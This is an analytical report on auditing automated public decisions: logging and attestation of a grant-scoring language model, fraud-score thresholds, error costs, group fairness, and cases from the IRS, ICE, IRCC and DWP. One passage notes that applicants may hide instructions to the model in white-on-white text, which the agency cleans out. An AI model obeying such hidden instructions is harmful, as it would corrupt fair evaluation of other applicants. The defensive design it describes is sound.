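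Kroll and colleagues want automated decisions to meet a standard they call procedural regularity. An agency should set its rule before knowing whom it will affect, and apply the same rule to everyone. Others should be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs, and nobody with an interest in the result should control any random choice. To check this without publishing the rule, they combine cryptographic commitments, which bind the agency to a rule, with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the agency applied that rule to a claim without revealing the rule or the claimant's data. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* presents a protocol of this type that produces audit logs whose integrity the public can check.

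These measures protect the record only after it is written. If the software wrongly logs that the official opened the whole file, the chain will preserve the mistake. It also won't reveal an event that nobody logged, although an auditor may find gaps by comparing the log with the number of claims received and letters sent. An office can also apply a wrong rule consistently, as in Robodebt.

### Proving which model ran without exposing it

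A hash chain can show that nobody has altered the entry naming the summariser's version, but not that this version was running. Remote attestation, a way to verify from outside what software a computer has loaded, can provide that evidence. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs such a system for agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring criteria secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, but an appeals body wants proof that the agency used the approved model and criteria.

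The agency signs and publishes a manifest, a list of hashes of the approved model, criteria, prompt template and software. It then loads these components into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose encrypted memory even the operator cannot read. The processor hashes them and signs a report of the hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report also includes a new number from the outside verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier checks the signature, the number and that the hashes match the manifest, since any other model or set of criteria would have produced a different hash.

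After scoring an application, the system signs a bundle containing the scores, the written justification, a timestamp and several hashes before the result leaves the protected area. One hash identifies the file that the applicant submitted, and another identifies the cleaned text that the model received. The agency cleans the text because applicants can hide instructions to the model in a document, for instance in white letters on a white page. The signed bundle goes into a log that reveals deletions and changes.

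In Marsh's office, an auditor could use the hash of the cleaned text to confirm that a stored copy matched what the summariser had received. She could then search the copy for the physiotherapist's note. If the note was missing, it had been lost in scanning or cleaning. Otherwise, the summariser had left it out.

The design has several weak points, most of which Bicakci acknowledges. The cleaning happens outside the protected area, so an auditor must check it separately. Everyone must trust the chip manufacturer and its firmware. An agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and he would prefer an independent body to hold it. He reports no trial of the complete system and says agencies would need to measure how much it slows the model. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the reliance on special hardware, but he considers them far too demanding for large language models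 at present.

Neither a hash chain nor remote attestation proves that a decision was right or fair. Bicakci says that a poorly trained model will produce poor evaluations that pass every check. The signature on a written justification proves that the system produced the text, but not that the stated reasons led to the score. An agency in the IRS's position would gain more from writing down its tests than from attesting a model whose tests nobody can see.

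### How much to keep, and for how long

A complete record of Marsh's claim would repeat her medical history in the original file, the prompt and the summary, and would track the official's work minute by minute. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording threatens privacy and that a reviewer may miss the important page among thousands. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them.

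An office can reduce the duplication by storing each document once and putting only its hash in the log. It can then delete the document later without breaking the log's hash chain. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a more elaborate record-keeping scheme that prevents back-dating and still permits "accountable deletion". But a hash cannot restore a deleted document, so the office has to choose the deletion date carefully. It could also use reading times only for audits, not for staff appraisals.

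Another way to store less is to keep full records for only some cases. Solozobov describes three levels of detail, which he calls lightweight, sampled and full. Sampling is reasonable for monitoring a system, but if Marsh's claim fell outside the sample, there would be no full record from which to reconstruct the decision. A fairer rule would keep full records for every refusal, every claim sent to verification, and a random sample of the claims that passed, so that an auditor could check that sample for false negatives.

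The law lets organisations decide much of what to record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include the times of use and the people who verified a match. It prescribes no fields for a benefits fraud score, so a log might comply while lacking much of what the table contains.

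Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs that it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties.

The six-month minimum is too short for a claim like Marsh's. The official refused it in the fifth month, so an office that kept its logs for only six months could delete the record of her summary and score about a month later, perhaps before anyone heard her appeal. The requirement to keep logs for a suitable period is a good argument for keeping them longer. The office could count the period from the final decision and keep the record at least until the time for appeals has passed. It would need to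 keep records even longer to find everyone affected by a fault discovered years later, though the model version, score and threshold may be enough for that without the medical file.

Under *Statement 4* of Australia's technical standard for government AI, agencies "must" provide end-to-end auditability, but the logging details are only listed as things this "may include". Some of these details are valuable, such as a record of who changed a system, on what authority and why, which would show who had moved a threshold. Europe's Article 12 does not spell out that record. The Australian list also mentions "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs. An agency that disabled it could tell an auditor who had last updated Marsh's summariser, but could not produce the text that the official read.

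## Where should a score's threshold be set, and who should set it?

A full record would show which threshold sent Helen Marsh's claim to verification and who approved it, but not whether the threshold was sensible. That depends on how many honest people the office is willing to investigate to catch one more bad claim. A data scientist can work out how many honest people would be investigated and how many bad claims would be caught at each threshold, but choosing the threshold is a policy decision.

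### What two thresholds do to 100,000 claims

Suppose Marsh's office receives 100,000 claims a year. Of these, 3,000 (3%) contain a serious error that the office wants to catch, and the other 97,000 are sound. The office is considering two thresholds for the fraud score.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 2,100 (70%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Bad claims missed | 900 | 1,800 |
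| Sound claims flagged | 9,700 (10%) | 1,940 (2%) |
| All flags | 11,800 | 3,140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 38% |

Most flags are wrong at either threshold because sound claims outnumber bad ones 32 to one, and wrongly flagging even a small percentage of the sound ones affects a lot of people. If a vendor tested the same model on a sample in which half the claims were bad, 88% of the flags at the lower threshold would be right, so an auditor should ask what share of the test cases were bad.

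Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model classifies 89% of claims correctly at the lower threshold and 96% at the higher one, but an office that flagged none would be right about 97% of them.

The best way to compare the thresholds is to look at the claims that fall between them. Lowering the threshold adds 8,660 flags, of which 900 are correct. That is about 10%, well below the 18% average for all flags at the lower threshold. For each extra bad claim it catches, the office investigates between eight and nine more honest people.

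### Turning the costs of errors into a threshold

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a claim contains a serious error, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag does harm only if the claim is sound. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The office should flag the claim when flagging costs less:

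(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The rule assumes that an investigation will find the error and that the costs are the same for every claim. C_FN should also be net of the staff time that a check would have taken.

Suppose a missed error costs the office 2,000, in whatever currency, and a wrong flag costs 100 in wasted staff time. Under the rule, the office should flag any claim with a probability of error above 100 / 2,100, or about 5%. If the office also counts the harm to an honest claimant who waits months for her money, and values it at 400, a wrong flag costs 500 and the cut-off rises to 500 / 2,500, or 20%.

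The second calculation uses the same model and claims, but it reverses the choice of threshold. If each wrong flag is costed at 100, the lower threshold is cheaper, with errors costing 2.77 million a year against 3.79 million for the higher one. At 500, the higher threshold is cheaper, at 4.57 million against 6.65 million. The office makes a judgement about claimants' time even if it leaves this harm out of the calculation, because doing so values the harm at zero.

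Published cost estimates vary too widely to settle where the threshold should be. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from criminal justice in which a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Under the rule, these ratios would put the cut-off from 28% down to 6% or less. Benefit offices would need their own estimates, which would probably vary too.

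The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. A score is calibrated if about 20 in every 100 claims scored at 20% turn out to be bad, and the same holds at every other level. Many scores only rank cases, so a score of 80 out of 100 may not mean an 80% risk.

Some scores don't rank cases sensibly. From 2009 until it adopted a replacement in 2024, the IRS used a model with this flaw to choose which returns to audit among those claiming refundable credits, which it pays out even when they exceed the tax owed. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the model based its score on the number of warning rules a return triggered and the confidence attached to each. Under certain conditions, a return that triggered all the same rules as another, plus others, could get a lower score. Anyone applying the cost rule to these scores would first have had to check them against real outcomes.

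### When the number of investigators sets the threshold

Many offices never do this calculation, because they set the threshold by how many claims their staff can check. If Marsh's office has 20 investigators who can each check 157 claims a year, it can check 3,140 claims. It ranks all claims by score and works down the list until it has checked that many, which here happens at the higher threshold.

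According to GAO, the IRS division that selects refundable-credit returns for audit first plans its monthly workload, with staff hours as one of the limits. It then audits returns from the highest score down until it has met that workload.

A threshold of this kind moves without anyone deciding to move it. If claims to Marsh's office doubled and the staff stayed the same, investigators would reach only half as far down the ranking, and a claim like hers might not be investigated. Changes in budget or priorities can move the threshold further. In fiscal year 2023, the IRS started 183,607 audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for people on low to moderate incomes. The next year it started 86,521. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, the agency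 had moved staff to other work, partly to reduce racial disparities. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in fiscal year 2024, so the old and new cut-off scores are not comparable.

An office that is short of staff can reasonably investigate fewer claims than the cost rule would justify, but it should not investigate more just because it has staff to spare. The office should calculate the probability of error for the last claim its investigators reach. If that is 30% and the cost rule sets the threshold at 20%, the office has a case for more investigators. If it is 8%, investigators are checking people whose claims fall below the threshold, and they should stop earlier.

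That comparison works only if the office counts its correct flags honestly. The IRS judges how well it selects audits mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax return as it was. A low rate is supposed to show that the IRS is auditing the right people. But GAO found that the IRS also counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer never replies and the IRS withholds the refund. Between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen by its main system ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

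The effect could be large in Marsh's office. Suppose a quarter of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the lower threshold, including Marsh, fail to reply in time, and the office records each as a correct flag. The office would then report 4,525 correct flags out of 11,800, or 38%, the true figure for the higher threshold.

IRS officials told GAO that earlier research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who don't reply, though they accepted that some are probably eligible. The distortion at the IRS may therefore be smaller than in this example. GAO recommended that the agency calculate the rate with and without the people who don't reply, which any office could do from its existing records.

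### Why two groups cannot have equal errors and equally reliable flags

A single threshold can affect groups differently even if the system has no data on group membership. Suppose half of the 100,000 claims come from group A and half from group B. The base rate, the share of claims that contain a serious error, is 2% in group A and 4% in group B. At the higher threshold, the office still makes 1,200 correct flags and 1,940 wrong ones overall.

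| | Group A (1,000 bad claims) | Group B (2,000 bad claims) |
|---|---|---|
| **If error rates are equal** | | |
| Bad claims flagged | 400 (40%) | 800 (40%) |
| Sound claims flagged | 980 (2%) | 960 (2%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 45% |
| **If flags are equally reliable** | | |
| Bad claims flagged | 400 (40%) | 800 (40%) |
| Sound claims flagged | 647 (1.3%) | 1,293 (2.7%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 38% |

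In the upper half of the table, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in group A. In the lower half, a flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but honest people in group B are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

Chouldechova proved that this is a general problem. With p now standing for a group's base rate, she showed that

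false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the first term differs between them and the second does not, so at least one of the error rates must differ too. The office could give both groups the same false positive rate, but the share of bad claims it catches in group B would then be only about half the share it catches in group A. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or in extreme cases, such as a model that never flags a sound claim.

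Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a score with equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

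Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found a similar conflict in the scores themselves, so moving the threshold cannot remove it. As Chouldechova summarises their result, if a score is calibrated, the two groups cannot have the same average score both among people who will reoffend and among people who will not.

An agency has to choose which kind of equality matters most for each use of a score, and state its choice. If a flag delays a disability payment, there is a strong case for equalising false positive rates, because they measure an honest claimant's risk of being flagged. Equally reliable flags matter more if officials treat a flag as evidence against the person. Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise the false positive rates, but the office would then treat identical claims differently depending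 on the claimant's group, which equality law may forbid.

The agency can also reduce the harm a flag does. In a simple model where a high score brings a heavier penalty, Chouldechova showed that the average gap between groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their error rates. Verification adds about 110 days to a claim in Marsh's office. In the lower half of the table, the false positive rates differ by about 1.4 percentage points, so honest people in group B wait about a day and a half longer on average. Almost all of that wait falls on the few who are flagged. Halving the extra delay would halve the gap without changing the model.

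All of this assumes the base rates are correct, and they may be wrong. If an office has always investigated group B more, it will have found more errors in that group's claims, even if both groups make the same number. Before the office accepts the score's unequal error rates as unavoidable, it should estimate each group's base rate from randomly chosen claims.

### What the score predicts matters as much as the threshold

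The best evidence comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analysed about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014, and used a large set of randomly chosen returns. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), whom the IRS selects for audit largely by automated means that don't use race.

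To find the cause, the researchers built their own selection systems and tested them on EITC returns that the IRS had audited at random, so they knew how much tax each person had underreported. Each simulated system selected 1.45% of returns for audit, and the systems differed only in the quantity they used to rank the returns.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
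|---|---|---|
| IRS's own selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The systems selected Black claimants more often when they were designed to find overclaimed credits and less often when they were designed to find all underreported tax, because the two targets capture different errors. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest sums of underreported tax came mostly from people who hid business income, and those people were disproportionately not Black.

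The IRS could not have reversed this gap by moving the threshold alone, because the simulated systems that targeted credits selected Black claimants more often even when they ranked returns perfectly. Some of the gap came from prediction errors, since it was 1.1 percentage points when the system ranked returns by actual overclaims and 1.75 points when it ranked them by predicted ones. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS used to check claims for children were more often missing the father's details for Black families.

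The IRS had practical reasons for its choice. It spent an average of $23 to audit an EITC return without substantial business income and $370 to audit one with it. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting total underreported tax would raise the cost of EITC audits almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same, but that the audits would find enough additional underreporting to exceed the added cost. In the short term, the agency would probably have to do fewer audits. Officials also pointed out to GAO that EITC claims have high rates of improper payments, which federal law requires agencies to report.

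The study's estimates of race are imperfect, so it gives a range for the overall disparity. Its simulated systems only approximate the confidential IRS ones and leave out other aims of auditing, such as deterrence. But the IRS's own researchers also found racial disparities, and the difference between the two targets in the table is too large for small errors in the method to explain.

The IRS (2023) then told Congress that it had adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live and that it was piloting two alternative selection methods. One pilot looks for wrongly claimed business expenses, in line with the study's findings. A year later, an advisory subcommittee wrote in the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) that it could not tell from the available data whether the changes would work. In May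 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS still had no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

The score in Marsh's office predicts whether a claim contains a false statement, so a trivial mistake counts as much as a large fraud. A score that predicted the amount of money at stake would flag different people. An auditor should ask the office to compare the two scores before discussing where the threshold belongs.

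### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

An agency can also change what happens to people by removing one of the recommendations its tool can give. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people whom the United States wants to deport, has used a risk assessment tool since 2012. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the government meant the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond.

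Until June 2017, ICE's risk assessment tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then stopped it from recommending release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to measure its effect. Officers could still release people, but the share of decisions that ended in release fell from around 10% to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice.

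The change had the same effect on the tool's advice as a release threshold that nobody could meet. An auditor who tested only how well the tool predicted danger or flight might have missed it, because the fault was in how ICE used the prediction.

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told Quartz it had made the change to match an executive order on border security. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* adds that the order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people until their hearings. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that ICE also said the tool could still make recommendations on bond.

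Policy had shaped the tool before. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million of the tool's assessments from 2012 to 2016, found that policy preferences had led to factors being added, removed and reweighted in the algorithm.

An elected government may decide, within the law, to detain more people. But officers can no longer use a "risk assessment" to identify low-risk people if it can never recommend release. If ICE wanted a policy of detention, a named official could have signed an instruction, which lawyers and courts could then have examined as a policy. Evans and Koulish (2020) argue in *Manipulating Risk* that the tool should rely on established signs of danger and flight, that the department should re-evaluate the tool's logic against outcomes, and that detainees and immigration judges should be able to challenge its assessments.

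### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should first ask for the name of the person responsible for the threshold. That person should be an official with authority over the decisions the score affects, because the vendor and the data scientists have no mandate to decide how long an honest claimant should wait. Their job is to show the official what effect each possible threshold would have. A system with several thresholds, such as the Australian algorithm that helps set levels of care, needs an official responsible for each one.

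The owner should give written reasons for the threshold, including what the score predicts, how serious the office considered each kind of error, whether staff numbers limited the choice, and which measure of fairness took priority. Reasons are hard to reconstruct later. When GAO asked about the IRS's selection rules, the agency produced a 2001 assessment of how well they worked, but it contained no justification for choosing them. Some of the risk scores varied by sex and had not changed since 2001. IRS officials said they had regularly evaluated the rules' performance, which is useful but doesn't explain why a person's sex should affect the score.

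The auditor also needs results for neighbouring thresholds so that the owner can compare options. Suppose the office tests a middle threshold that catches 55% of bad claims and flags 5% of sound ones.

| Threshold | Bad claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Share of added flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1,200 | 1,940 | 38% (all flags) |
| Middle | 1,650 | 4,850 | 13% |
| Lower | 2,100 | 9,700 | 8% |

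Each step down in the threshold catches another 450 bad claims, but the first step flags another 2,910 sound claims and the second another 4,850. If the office's costs give a cut-off of 10%, the middle threshold is the best of the three. The same table for each major group of claimants would show which groups receive the extra flags. The office would again need to check a random sample of unflagged claims to fill in the column for bad claims.

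A change log should record every change to the threshold, with the old and new values, the date, the reason and the expected effect. It should also record other changes that have the same result, such as a new model, a different target, a removed recommendation or a smaller team of investigators. The IRS agreed to start a log after TIGTA found that one division's planned audit numbers did not match the agency-wide plan. That log covers planned audit numbers, which help to determine the cut-off because the IRS works down a ranking, but an auditor would also need the score of the last return selected.

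Somebody other than the owner should approve any change to the threshold that would affect many people, because a manager may have a reason to lower it to meet a savings target or raise it to reduce a backlog. The approver should see the expected effects before the change and the actual ones a few months later. If an office needs to act faster during a sudden wave of fraud, it could make a temporary change that expires unless the approver confirms it. With the ICE tool, a second official would have seen an estimate of the fall in releases before the change took effect.

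### How much of this to publish

Agencies often keep thresholds secret because they reasonably worry that claimants would game them. Elzayn and colleagues saw how the IRS selects returns, but agency policy barred them from publishing details that would let taxpayers manipulate their chances of an audit.

The risk depends on what a claimant can do with the information. She can easily change an amount she reports herself, but she cannot fake an employer's payroll record that the office gets directly from the tax authority. A cut-off of 70 out of 100 is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the model calculates the score. Some disclosure also helps the office. If Marsh had known that gaps in payroll records caused delays, she could have sent proof of her employer's bankruptcy with her application.

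An agency can therefore keep its exact rules secret and still publish what the score predicts, who is responsible for the threshold, how many people it flags, how often the flags are right and how error rates differ between groups. The American government has already disclosed that the IRS uses child custody and birth records to select returns and does not consider race or where a taxpayer lives. The agency can keep exact weights and current cut-offs confidential if an outside auditor has full access to them, and it can publish old ones once they are no longer useful to fraudsters. Random checks also help, because someone who has learned the rules still cannot be sure of avoiding an investigation.

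The risk of gaming does not justify all secrecy, so an agency that wants to withhold a threshold should have to explain how someone could use it to cheat. Detainees, for example, could not have exploited knowing that ICE's tool had stopped recommending release, because no answer they gave would have changed the recommendation. According to Vice, a Reuters investigation revealed the change the following year, and Koulish and Evans had to obtain their data on the tool through freedom of information requests.

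## How can routing harm people when a human still decides?

The threshold determines whose claims go to the verification queue in Helen Marsh's office. An official decides every claim in both the verification and ordinary queues, but people with equally sound claims can still do worse in verification. They wait longer and have to prove more, and the official may already suspect them.

### Delay, scrutiny and suspicion

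Even if Marsh wins, a payment that arrives months late won't undo an eviction. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's welfare department, used to pause some claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, while officials checked the ones its AI tool had flagged. The DWP ended these pauses after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

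The queue also changes what a claimant has to prove. Everyone in verification has to send bank statements, but few people in the ordinary queue do. Each request can help the office find a real error, but it also sets a deadline that the claimant may miss, as Marsh did. If one honest claimant in ten misses it, sending claims to verification will lead to refusals unrelated to entitlement.

An official who knows that a claim came from verification may also read it with more suspicion. That suspicion has some basis, since a flagged claim is more likely than an average one to contain an error. But the score already reflects Marsh's payroll gap, so an official who treats the flag and the gap as two separate reasons for doubt counts the same fact twice.

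These harms need different remedies. Hiding the flag from the official could remove the extra suspicion, but Marsh would still wait five months and get the same letter.

### How past checks shape the next model

Officials find errors where they look, and developers often use those findings to train the next model. This can create a feedback loop.

Suppose an office covers two districts, North and South, with 10,000 claims each, and 5% of the claims in each district contain an error. The office can investigate 1,000 claims a year. Out of habit it picks 800 from the North and 200 from the South, at random within each district, and finds 40 errors in the North and 10 in the South.

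A developer now trains a model on all 20,000 claims and labels as correct the 19,000 that nobody investigated. In this data, errors appear to be four times as common in the North (0.4% against 0.1%), so the model ranks northern claims higher. If the office then investigates the 1,000 highest-ranked claims, all of them may be northern. In that case, it finds 50 errors, the same total as before, but none in the South, so the next model learns to predict that southern claims are always correct.

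The developer wrongly treated a missing outcome as a good one. Training only on the 1,000 investigated claims would have shown a 5% error rate in both districts. That solution works here because the office chose which claims to investigate at random within each district. If investigators had picked claims that looked suspicious, the investigated claims would not have represented the rest.

Officials' decisions can also create a feedback loop. DWP uses a model to assess requests for advances, which are payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* states that the model learns from the outcomes of past requests. DWP's fairness assessment, *UC Advances Model* (2025), states that the department counts a referral as correct if an official then refuses the advance. A wrongful refusal therefore makes the model look more accurate, and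 may also teach it to flag similar people.

### Canada's visitor-visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began sorting online visitor-visa applications from China with computer analytics in a 2018 pilot, and IRCC (2022) extended the approach to all visitor-visa applications from abroad. The process has four steps:

1. The system sorts applications by complexity, using rules that come partly from officers and partly from data analysis.
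2. It automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada had approved to visit in the past ten years.
3. An officer checks whether these applicants are admissible, a separate test that covers matters such as security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can reopen the question of eligibility if new information comes up.
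4. All other applications go to officers, who assess both eligibility and admissibility.

The system never refuses an application or recommends refusal, but that safeguard doesn't make the routes equal. An applicant on the routine route has passed one of the two tests before an officer opens the file, while everyone else has to persuade an officer on both.

IRCC does not tell officers the triage rules or give them the system's analysis. In *Is This Not Enough?*, a study of the system's official impact assessment and of applicants' Reddit posts, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a way to insulate officers' judgement from the algorithm. It can do so only in part, because an officer who receives a file for an admissibility check alone can tell that the system found it routine.

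IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) rates the system at Level II, moderate impact, but rates its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It describes processes for testing bias and logging officers' overrides, but notes that many of the supporting documents are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check the results. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model in 2018, but the assessment notes that this review does not cover everything in the 2019 directive on automated decisions. The reviewers focused on how IRCC had built the model, a decision tree they praised for its transparency, rather than on how officers made decisions.

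The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months. Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date. But if the training data included automatic approvals, the model would learn from its own output, and frequent retraining could speed up this feedback loop. IRCC could prevent this by sending a random share of routine applications to officers for a full assessment and training the model on those results.

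Applicants' posts show why "little to no impact" may understate the harm of waiting. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, so a visa that arrived in December would have been too late. Officers had already refused them once, and she feared another refusal would hurt their future chances. The posts cannot show that triage caused a delay, because they come from people who chose to write about their problems and Das and colleagues could not see which route each application had taken.

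Canada requires an impact assessment for a tool only if it makes or recommends an administrative decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. The visitor-visa triage has an assessment because it is part of a system that approves eligibility. The tool that assigns study permit applications to officers does not need one, even though its choice of queue could also affect how long a student waits.

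### Britain's visa streaming tool

From 2015, the British Home Office used a streaming tool to triage visa applications. It rated each one green, amber or red, based partly on nationality, and red applications received more scrutiny. Officers still made every decision, but they could see the rating when they did.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced itself, because refusals counted against a nationality, which led to more red ratings and more refusals. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, but it withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case, so no judge ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

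Canada's system avoids some of these problems because it automates only favourable findings and doesn't give officers a risk rating. But applicants who don't qualify for the faster route can still be at a disadvantage, and an auditor would need to know how often applicants of each nationality fail to qualify.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

In 2026, DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff ask claimants for evidence that their payments are right. A minister had told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases (Western, 2024, *Universal Credit*).

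IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model only helps to select claims, and that DWP staff decide what happens to them. Existing safeguards and equality standards apply, and the department says it will consider alternatives if the model performs badly. It will keep some of the selection criteria secret to protect the benefit system.

None of this limits how many honest people the model sends for review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, told IBTimes UK that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-British people. The best published evidence concerns the advances model. It was the only model DWP had deployed by October 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model's fairness assessment compares how often it referred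 different groups in 2024–25 and how often those referrals were correct.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

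The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying. The model referred them far more often than people aged 35 to 44, but a smaller share of the referrals was correct, so each request from the older group was more than 2.8 times as likely to face a check that ended in approval. People who reported an illness were less likely to be referred, which doesn't fit the critics' claim about disabled people. But a reported illness is not the same as a legal disability, and Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had found disparities related to disability.

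DWP argues that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so false requests may resemble genuine ones from a particular group. It found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but decided to retrain the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined confidential information about the model. It accepted in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective. The gap in referrals could still come from other data that differs between nationalities.

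A wrong referral may do little harm in this case. DWP found that approved requests flagged by the model had a median delay of one day, compared with no delay for requests that no fraud control flagged. However, a few people could still have waited much longer, and someone who needs an advance may have no money for food. A Targeted Case Review also requires more from people, so the new model could do more harm with the same error rate.

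Critics also note that only 21% of the reviews find an error. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. The other 906,000 or so reviews found nothing wrong. The errors include underpayments, so some claimants with incorrect claims were owed money.

This 21% comes from the existing reviews, before DWP began testing the new model. The share fell from 32% in 2022–23 to 20% in 2024–25 as the programme grew from 24,180 reviews a year to 923,630. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), reports that the programme started with lower-risk cases, which makes it less likely that the share fell because reviewers had run out of the most suspicious claims. To judge from this share whether the selection works, DWP would need to know how many errors the same reviewers would find in claims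 chosen at random.

### How to test a queue

An office can find out what its queues do by letting chance decide where some claims go. Marsh's office could do it like this:

1. Score every claim as usual and store the score.
2. For a small random share of claims, ignore the score and let a lottery choose between verification and the ordinary queue.
3. Remove the score, the flag and the name of the queue from the file before an official decides the claim.
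4. Record the waiting time, the documents requested and the result.
5. Have a separate team check all the lottery claims equally thoroughly, without knowing which queue they went through or what the official decided.

The last step is necessary because verification staff look harder and so find more errors. Suppose the lottery includes 400 claims that scored just above the threshold, as Marsh's did, and the separate team finds 20 bad claims in each half.

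| | Verification | Ordinary queue |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 200 |
| Median wait | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| Claimants asked for bank statements | 200 | 24 |
| Refusals | 36 | 16 |
| Bad claims refused | 18 | 12 |
| Sound claims refused | 18 | 4 |

Verification stopped six more bad claims but also refused 14 more sound ones. The office could not have learned this from the verification queue alone, because the queue would not show what happened to the same kind of claim elsewhere. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews, has the same limitation. Its 22 interviewees had all gone through a review, so the interviews can show how reviews affect people but not how similar claimants fared without one.

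Hiding the queue from officials may not work perfectly, since they can infer it from a year of bank statements in the file. To measure the effect of the flag itself, the office could give two groups of officials copies of the same files and show the flag to only one group.

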